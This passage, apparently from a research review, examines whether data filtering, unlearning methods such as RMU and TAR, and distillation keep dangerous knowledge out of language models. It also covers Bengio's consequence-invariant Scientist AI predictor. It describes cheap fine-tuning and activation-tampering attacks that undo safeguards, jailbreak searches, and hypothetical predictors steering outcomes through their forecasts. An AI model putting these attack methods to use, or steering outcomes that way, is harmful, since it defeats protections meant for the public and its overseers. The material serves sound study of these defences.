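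The protection is tiny in absolute terms. The largest model was trained on 20.6 billion tokens, about 20 per weight. Recovery took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 per cent of that number. After document filtering alone, recovery took 0.0005 per cent.

The cost is just as small. Training takes six operations per weight and token, so 2.09 million tokens take 6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million = 1.3 × 10^16 operations. At the speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, that takes about 40 seconds and costs about 4 cents. Glarou and Jaggi report the learning rate that worked fastest, so an attacker would spend more than this on finding good settings.

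Their experiments also show that a model's apparent ignorance of a domain doesn't reliably indicate how well it resists relearning it. The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, keeps a running record of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, a model with 224 million weights became far worse at predicting medical text than when each had its own. But the model with the shared record needed less fine-tuning to recover, and nearly all the additional damage disappeared within the first few steps.

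### Why recovery is cheap

A 7,000-fold slowdown is compatible with recovery after only 0.23 million tokens, as in Glarou and Jaggi's largest token-filtered model, because the model learns from different text in each case. The slowdown indicates how little medicine a model picks up from text about everything else. An attacker trains the model on text that is entirely medical. The model already has grammar, a large vocabulary and much of the related science, so it only has to learn the medicine.

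The slowdown also turns modest differences in loss into huge ratios, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used for training. A model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation then has a loss only 7,000^0.05 = 1.56 times as high. Closing that gap with general text would take 7,000 times as much computation, but a little medical text can close it.

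Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could efficiently train the missing knowledge back in for trusted users, but that doing so would be quite expensive for an adversary. Glarou and Jaggi's figures make the claim about adversaries doubtful, at least for models of this size and for knowledge available in public articles.

Maiwald and colleagues also found, in biology, that filtering was effective but could be undone cheaply. They trained protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing sequences restored its ability to predict viral proteins,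 at a cost of $47 to $79.

This matters because developers of biological models already use such filters. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* notes that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 deliberately excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from its training data.

That 2025 paper tested whether fine-tuning on such viruses undoes the filter. Maiwald and colleagues report that another team improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities this way.

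The cost of recovery varies widely between studies.

| Study | Weights | Domain left out | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, stricter filter | 254 million | biology | 92 million | 2.5 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | viral proteins | at most 1.4 billion | 0.4 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | biological threats | about 305 million | 0.06 |
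| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 1.03 billion | medicine | 2.09 million | 0.01 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | 1.03 billion | medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005 |

These figures are not comparable across methods, because the domains, attacks and definitions of recovery differ. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical articles before it learns many facts. In longer attacks, the DETER models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone. In the protein experiments, however, recovery seems to have been genuine, because when Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered model further on laboratory measurements, it performed almost exactly like the unfiltered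 one.

It is unclear whether larger models will be harder to restore. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of pretraining computation. Part of this disagreement arises because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the same number of recovery tokens would have been a smaller share for a larger model. Even if restoring the protein model cost a hundred times as much, the total would be under $8,000.

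The need for data may therefore be a better barrier than the need for computation. It is a weak barrier for viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it could be stronger for expertise that few people have written down. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering one group of viruses mostly affected predictions for that group, which suggests that an attacker would need data on the particular viruses of interest. However, fine-tuning the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins still closed 63 per cent of its original gap in predicting viral mutations.

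### What filtering leaves in place

Filtering removes a topic from the training data and is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models kept their scores in 53 non-biology subjects and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. A model trained without virology would therefore still be capable and general, and it could still reason about a virology paper that someone gave it, as the experiment with abstracts showed.

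Filtering out virology would also change autonomy little, because it would not remove the software skills that METR's tasks mostly test, though none of these studies measured how long a task their models could finish alone. Filtering out programming might shorten a model's time horizon, but it would also remove much of what people use these models for. Roland and colleagues isolated only Lisp, a rare programming language, and they warn that a clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily.

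Filtering also does not reliably remove tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that another team's models, trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Rathi and Radford are more hopeful and suggest filtering out text about how developers test and monitor AI, so that a model would be worse at evading tests and monitoring, but they have not tried it.

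## What fine-tuning restores or adds in a finished model

If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a finished model, filtering the pretraining data would mean repeating the pretraining, which would be very expensive. Developers usually change the finished model instead. They can train it to refuse questions about the target domain, or try to remove the knowledge, which is called unlearning. But a small amount of further fine-tuning has reversed most of these changes.

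### Refusing, hiding and deleting

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests but leaves its knowledge intact, so a suitably worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, can still elicit the answer. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge so that no jailbreak can elicit it. In practice, an unlearning method may delete the knowledge from the weights, or it may only stop ordinary questions from eliciting it.

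Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion with facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from random variation in training.

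A model can score low on a test of dangerous knowledge and still contain that knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs. The method lowered one model's score on the cybersecurity part of the WMDP test from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent (guessing would score 25) and lowered its general knowledge score by less than a point. It did not change the weights, so the model still contained everything it had learned.

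Fine-tuning can show whether a model's knowledge was deleted or only hidden. A model without the knowledge has to learn each fact from the new training data, but if the knowledge is only hidden, a few examples may make all of it accessible again, including facts that were not in those examples.

### How representation misdirection works

Much of the later testing concerned representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced together with the test. RMU changes a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the network reads a text. It has four steps:

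1. The developer collects texts to forget, such as the biology papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, and texts to retain. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for the second set.
2. The developer chooses one layer and a random direction **u**, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Training pushes the layer's activations on the texts to forget towards c**u**, where c is a large number. Later layers have difficulty processing such large activations.
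4. The same training penalises any change in the activations on the texts to retain, using a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

If h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the frozen copy, the training minimises

L = mean ‖h(forget) − c**u**‖² + α · mean ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where α determines how strongly the method protects other knowledge. Only three layers need to change.

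RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, and the larger Yi-34B's from 75.3 to 30.7. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one or two points. But RMU also removed much of Zephyr's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the subjects it targeted.

Li and colleagues gave two reasons to think that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations picked the right answers barely more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks also failed after more than seven hours, though it had broken the original model in under 50 steps. But they conceded that RMU, because it changes so few layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They intended it mainly for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before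 offering the model to users, so their threat model did not include fine-tuning after unlearning.

### Testing whether the knowledge was gone

Deeb and Roger designed a test that can detect hidden knowledge without teaching it again. They applied unlearning to 785 facts, then fine-tuned the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so a model could answer the last 157 questions only if it still had the knowledge. They measured

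recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For RMU and two other methods, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent on facts the model had learned in pretraining. Even complete deletion would give a recovery rate above zero, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. If the original model gets 70 per cent and guessing gets 25, complete deletion gives a rate of 36 per cent, far below the measured results. Fine-tuning recovered most of the target facts even when RMU was so aggressive that it ruined the model's other knowledge.

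When Deeb and Roger instead tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent, close to real deletion. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be more superficial and easier to remove, so researchers who test unlearning on invented facts can overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

A low recovery rate would not prove deletion, since a method could hide each fact in a different way. The test is also unsuitable for skills. Programming, for example, does not divide into independent facts, so a developer who trained a model on some of it could not be sure that the rest came from the old weights.

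In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning is any better than refusal training. They compared versions of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, with negative preference optimisation (NPO, another unlearning method), and with ordinary refusal training. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge. The original model scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP-Bio.

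| Treatment | Score after treatment, per cent | Score after ten unrelated examples, per cent | Share of the loss recovered, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80 |

By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three versions recovered fully. Those examples cannot have taught the model the missing biology, so it must have kept that knowledge. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model to 64.7 per cent by intervening in its activations, without changing any weights. But RMU made the right answers much harder to read from the model's intermediate layers than refusal training did.

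In 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues ran broader tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tried 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, which they had produced with eight unlearning methods. Five attacks used only prompts, and six tampered with the model's weights or activations. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores in per cent for some of the methods, and conversation quality scores out of 10.

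| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted the attacks, but the model trained with it could hardly hold a conversation. If each of the 16 steps used 64 passages of 512 tokens, an attack would process about half a million tokens and cost about 8 cents at the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

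These results are less of a problem for a company that keeps its weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. Prompt attacks raised the score by only two points for the model treated with representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking. Unlearning can therefore support a claim that users can't access the knowledge in the deployed system, though someone may still find a better prompt. Fine-tuning also gives a cautious estimate of what such prompts could achieve. It did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and as well as secret attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

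*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports WMDP scores close to chance and better preservation of general knowledge than aggressive alternatives. RMU already had near-chance scores in 2024, so such scores alone are not evidence that a newer method deletes anything.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers assume that people will fine-tune an open-weight model, so they try to make its safeguards harder to remove. TAR first pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random directions, much as RMU does. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025) reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. Its developers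 reported that a model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models their developers had released. For RepNoise, they kept the same data, code and settings but shuffled the training examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without RepNoise. TAR had the same weakness. Other small changes, such as a different version of the training software or a slightly different question format in the tests, also made the defences look much weaker.

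Attack length may explain why this result seems to contradict Che and colleagues, who found that TAR resisted nearly all their fine-tuning attacks. Their attacks lasted at most 16 steps, while those on TAR in the re-evaluation lasted 1,000.

Qi and colleagues compare testing a model's resistance to fine-tuning with certifying a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. To make an equivalent claim about a model, evaluators would have to specify the attacker's data, computation and methods, and repeat the attack with varied details. Some developers now test their own models with such fine-tuning attacks before release. Such a rating would still be hard to trust, because there are far more ways to change billions of weights than to open a safe.

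Newer defences have not helped much, as the title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) indicates. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is not enough, because someone running a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that an attacker may soon have an AI assistant that can do the engineering. The attacker's lack of skill would then no longer protect the model, and a safeguard would only make the attack more expensive.

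### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why correcting a model's outputs is not enough to remove a capability. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were nearly identical on both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster because its weights still contained traces of the language.

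A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same oracle relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. An oracle is not available in practice, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The new model acquired the teacher's useful abilities but little of its hidden knowledge, because it learned from the teacher's outputs without copying its weights. Results were similar for removing multiplication and division.

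Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − a) θ_unlearned + a·b·N

where N is random noise, b sets the strength of the noise, and a sets how much of the old model to discard. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher while the damaged one recovers its useful abilities. A larger value of a makes the result harder to reverse but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

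The saving in compute may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured it in training steps. Running a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the operations in each step, so 60 to 80 per cent of the steps requires 80 to 107 per cent of the operations. The saving in labels is much more valuable to a developer who cannot sort an entire corpus.

UNDO has had less success on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model. It made the WMDP knowledge harder to recover, but the MMLU score fell by nearly 5 per cent, and other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. They repaired the model with only 0.015 per cent as much text as its pretraining used, and they expect a company with more computing power to do better.

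Even if that is right, distillation has at best matched data filtering, which can itself take little training to undo. Distillation can remove nearly all of the knowledge that was previously only hidden, but it doesn't stop anyone from teaching the model the subject again.

### Dangerous skill from harmless data

Fine-tuning can also give a model dangerous skills it never had, even when the training data is harmless. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied this for chemical weapons in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model whose safeguards block dangerous requests. The open-weight models would already attempt any request, so any improvement reflected greater skill.

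On eight chemical weapons tasks, fine-tuning closed about 39 per cent of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude without working safeguards. Most experiments used about 5,000 answers, and the gain grew with the amount of data and the strength of the model that supplied it. Answers from more distant fields, such as general science, helped much less, and training directly on harmful material helped more.

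The exact figure is uncertain because another AI model graded the answers. The grader agreed with human experts in 88 per cent of comparisons but caught only about half of the errors the team had deliberately introduced. Missed errors matter because one wrong solvent or temperature can make a chemical procedure useless.

This weakens any claim that a domain will stay absent from a model because the relevant text is hard to obtain, although it was not a test of unlearning. An attacker may be able to replace some of that text with harmless material from a neighbouring field, as in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments with proteins. Refusing to answer dangerous questions also protects the public less if other people can use the harmless answers from a company's model to improve their own.

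### Turning a conversational model into an agent

Fine-tuning can also raise autonomy, and it may take very little data. *LIMI: Less is More for Agency* (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model GLM-4.5 on 78 examples of complete, many-step tasks. The share of tasks the model completed on AgencyBench, a test of such work, rose from 47.4 to 74.6 per cent. Even at 100,000 tokens per example, the set would total 7.8 million tokens, about a fortieth of what O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models.

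The gains were uneven on other tests. The fine-tuned model beat Kimi-K2-Instruct, another open-weight model, by 45.6 per cent to 28.9 per cent in a simulation of shop customer service, but lost by 34.0 per cent to 38.0 per cent in an airline version.

GLM-4.5 could already complete nearly half the AgencyBench tasks before *LIMI* fine-tuned it on 78 examples, and its developers had trained it for agentic work. *LIMI* therefore does not show that 78 examples can turn any chatbot into an agent. The examples most likely taught the model to make better use of skills it already had, such as programming and planning. A model without those skills would presumably need far more training. The tests also did not measure a time horizon, so they do not show how much the fine-tuning increased the length of tasks the model could finish alone.

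For a claim of passivity, though, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning creates an ability or brings out an existing one. Aguirre's definition requires a system to stay passive under modest modification, and fine-tuning on 78 examples is modest by almost any standard. A general model that can program and plan but was trained only in conversation is much like one with hidden knowledge. It may do badly on long tasks today and much better after an inexpensive round of fine-tuning.

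Removing the underlying skills would make the model much less useful, and Deeb and Roger's test could not confirm that those skills were gone. A developer can still test the claim directly by fine-tuning the model on good examples of long tasks and measuring how much it improves. The result would support a claim only about fine-tuning with that amount of data. Some open-weight models, such as GLM 5.3, would fail before any fine-tuning.

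## Building a predictor that does not pursue goals

A developer could train a model that never acquires goals, instead of removing abilities from a finished one. The most detailed plan for this is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal. The system would be highly capable and general, but its core would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

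### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree and divide it into three pillars:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that brings them about.
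- Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge.

They argue that removing any one of intelligence, affordances or goal-directedness greatly reduces the risk. A brilliant system with a goal can't affect the world if it has no affordances. Without a goal, even a system with vast affordances has no reason to use them toward any particular end. Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

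Generality is not one of the pillars, and the other two properties in Aguirre's scheme do not match them exactly. His "autonomy" roughly combines affordances and goal-directedness. The claim about pillars is most convincing for deliberate harm, because a system without goals, such as the missile-warning computers of 1980, could still cause a disaster by accident.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attributes unintended goals in AI systems to current training methods. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who want to survive, persuade and sometimes deceive. Later training rewards the answers that evaluators like, so the model learns to influence its evaluators. The Scientist AI design is meant to prevent a model from acquiring goals in either way.

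### Turning text into statements

The design starts with the training data, which a process called contextualization would convert from ordinary text into true statements. It would mark direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven theorems as factual observations, and nearly everything else as communication acts, which record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would become the true statement that this claim appeared on the society's website in 2025.

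During training, the system has to explain these records. Whenever a source claims X, the candidate explanations must include "X is true". Suppose a drug has a 10 per cent chance of working, and a laboratory is three times as likely to report success if the drug works as if it doesn't. The laboratory's report raises the chance that the drug works to 25 per cent. An advertisement that would have appeared whether or not the drug worked leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

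Users would ask about X itself rather than what someone would say about X. In many fields, the training data contain few direct observations, so answering these questions depends on the system learning to judge claims from who made them and what else is known.

### Training towards a posterior

The drug example is a small case of Bayesian inference, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses in the light of evidence. Scientist AI applies the same idea to every statement it can express. If P₀ is the prior (the probabilities before any data) and D the training data, the target is the posterior

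P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

which is the probability of statement y in context x, given all the data. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours shorter explanations. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so they train a neural network, the predictor Q, to approximate it. Training starts from random weights and minimises an error J, which is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question.

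A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a proof. Q estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets of statements. The design tolerates misleading arguments from the Explainer because Q has to evaluate them.

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on what would happen if someone heard the answer. An answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. They also prove that, as training continues, it becomes rare for Q to be confident when the posterior is not. However, the proof assumes that Q converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, which is the main thing a sceptic would doubt. Some rare questions may still produce confident errors, which an adversary would look for.

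### Consequence invariance

A system that learns from the results of its own predictions can improve its accuracy by changing the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

Scientist AI's training is therefore supposed to be consequence-invariant, which means that nothing in it may reward or select a predictor for the real or predicted effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well each performed in use. Any visible effects of an answer can enter the data only for a later training run. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of an answer when someone asks about them.

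Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let σ be any reshuffling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ. In other words, it must treat futures alike if they differ only in ways to which the prior is indifferent. The exact posterior has this property, and so does a useless predictor that gives the same answer to every question. A partly trained predictor usually lacks it because of random errors, so the requirement applies to the training process.

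In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and moves one step up or down each turn. People react to the published forecast in a way that makes any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent come true. A predictor could use this to steer the number towards 5 while remaining perfectly accurate. An invariant predictor can't, because it has to treat up and down as mirror images, so any pull towards 5 would require an equal pull towards −5. It could still hold the number near zero, since zero is its own mirror image.

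Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence invariance is hard to test or certify from a system's answers. An inspector would have to examine the training code and the choices around it. Those choices matter because a company can follow the rules in each training run and still select for consequences, by discarding honest versions when customers dislike them and training new ones until sales improve.

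### Withholding risky answers

A predictor without goals would answer a poisoner's question as readily as a doctor's. The scaffold around it therefore uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer q, it asks how likely a designated harm H is if it releases q and if it withholds it. It then calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | withhold)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α.

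LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent and estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm if the user learns that answer. If the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, Δ would be about 3.7, a 42-fold increase in the odds of harm. The system then returns only a symbol meaning that it makes no prediction.

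People choose the harm and the threshold. The method also assumes that silence is safe, which may not hold for a system that gives medical or military warnings.

### The safety bound

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this comparison come from the posterior, so a danger that nobody could infer from the data does not count.

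They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their error J, and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

Their main result, Theorem 5.26, is that at every training step t

Probability(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

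The proof takes only a few lines. In each band, the fraction of dangerous predictors starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The average over all bands can't exceed the same product. The theorem itself requires only that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches a kind of predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start. To conclude that the system is safe, however, a developer needs several further assumptions:

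- **Rarity.** Dangerous predictors make up a tiny fraction of every band.
- **Little enrichment.** Training does not make them so much more common that it cancels out their rarity. Consequence invariance is the main reason to expect this.
- **Neutral inputs.** Nobody has chosen the prior or the data so that an honest predictor would cause harm.
- **An adequate guardrail.** Even the exact posterior, behind the guardrail, must keep the total risk below A_safe.

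Checking each answer separately does not establish the last assumption. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, and a risk of one in a million would become about 2 per cent.

#### How rare dangerous predictors are

The argument depends on how rarely random errors would add up to a harmful plan. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Similarly, a predictor has to make many mistakes that fit together to help carry out a complicated harmful plan. In the 2026 paper's example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. If a predictor wrongly approves each turn with probability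 0.01, independently of the others, it approves all 10,000 with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper also makes a geometric argument. Suppose a predictor's errors form an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, m of which matter for the harm. On average, m/d of the arrow's squared length lies in those m dimensions. With a million dimensions and 100 harmful ones, the chance that at least 1 per cent of the squared length lies in the harmful dimensions is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰ under the paper's formula.

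These numbers depend on the assumption that errors are independent or point in random directions. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so one mistaken generalisation can affect thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises. But without independence, the enormous exponents have much less support.

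An ignorant predictor can also make many matching mistakes without any coordination. If all its probabilities start near 50 per cent, it will rarely trigger the guardrail, which compares two probabilities that would usually differ too little. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this starting point would be cautious, because the predictor would not be assigning harm a low probability. The guardrail's failure to trigger matters little while the predictor releases only its own worthless answers, but if the same comparison decided whether a capable agent could act, it would allow nearly every action. Since R_shell is the maximum over all bands, a single band full of such predictors would make the bound useless for guarding an agent. A sharper version in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by weighting each band by how often training visits it.

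Enrichment raises a similar difficulty. If R_shell is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and C_bad is 10¹⁹⁰, the bound is 10⁻¹⁰. If C_bad is 10²⁰⁰, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Factors this large could arise because training finds networks that almost never occur at random. Comparing only predictors with similar errors removes the part of this effect that is due to accuracy, but other features that training favours could still be linked to danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice.

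### What remains to be shown

The different parts of the case have very different levels of support.

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound, given a finite C_bad | proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | proved |
| Confident errors become rare | proved if the predictor converges to the posterior |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | argued, with a proof only for errors in random directions |
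| Training does not greatly enrich them | argued |
| Questions in factual form mean what people intend | argued |
| Turning raw text into marked statements | requirements, but no finished algorithm |
| Approximating the posterior with reliable error estimates | future work |
| Dividing the total risk limit among separate answers | future work |

Someone who doubts the assumption about enrichment can rely on a simpler result. If the predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior's guardrail is adequate, the system becomes safe in the limit. This result can't be used to determine when training has gone far enough.

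*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments. Its announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The paper suggests several tests, such as checking whether the predictor gives the same answer to a rephrased question and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". Researchers could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Fine-tuning an existing language model with the new data and objective would take less compute, although the proposed system would start from random weights.

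### Whether an answer is an action

Researchers have long discussed whether an oracle, which only answers questions, can avoid being an agent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it pursues goals autonomously or has access to an environment. By that standard the Scientist AI predictor is not agentic, but adding a scaffold that lets it search databases would make the whole system agentic. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adopts a different view from theoretical neuroscience, in which an agent is an active predictor and both learning and acting minimise the same quantity. On this view prediction and agency are closely related, so it is very important that the predictor cannot reduce its errors by changing the world.

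But people consult an oracle because they intend to act on its answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer. They hold back if it is 10 per cent and invest if it is 90 per cent, and either answer becomes correct as a result. An answer of 80 per cent would also come true, though only precariously. Accuracy therefore gives the oracle no basis for choosing between these answers, even though its choice affects whether the company succeeds.

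Bengio and colleagues reply by separating the prediction from the decision to publish it. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced a given number, and no information about the result flows back into its training. The scaffold then looks for a number q that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, the system announces q)

If several numbers qualify, the scaffold picks one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. This removes the hidden choice from the predictor, but the system as a whole still chooses, and it still has a goal because its designers wrote in a preference for the safest future.

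Heitzig proposes to remove the choice by reporting a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule fixes in advance. Under fairly simple assumptions, this set is an interval from the probability without an announcement to the value that repeated announcements would reach. If the founder's chances without an answer were 40 per cent and repeated announcements would gradually push them down to 10 per cent, the oracle would report 10 to 40 per cent. Another version of the rule includes every number that would come true if announced, and would report 10 to 90 per cent. The designer has to choose between the two versions, but can do so before anyone asks a question. Either answer would still influence the founder, but Heitzig considers that influence the purpose of asking.

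#### Accuracy in a world that answers change

An oracle could avoid the problem by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, but this prediction will not describe what actually happens when reading the answer changes the outcome. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* also criticises the idea of a system that can predict the world but not model itself. In the 2026 design, the predictor does model the effects of its own answers.

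Predicting the effects of a hypothetical announcement is harder to learn than ordinary prediction, because the oracle gives only one answer to each question and nobody can observe what the other answers would have caused. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such announcements accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding simple artificial cases to the training data, in which forecasts affect outcomes in known ways. It is unclear how well what the oracle learns from these cases would apply to elections or financial markets.

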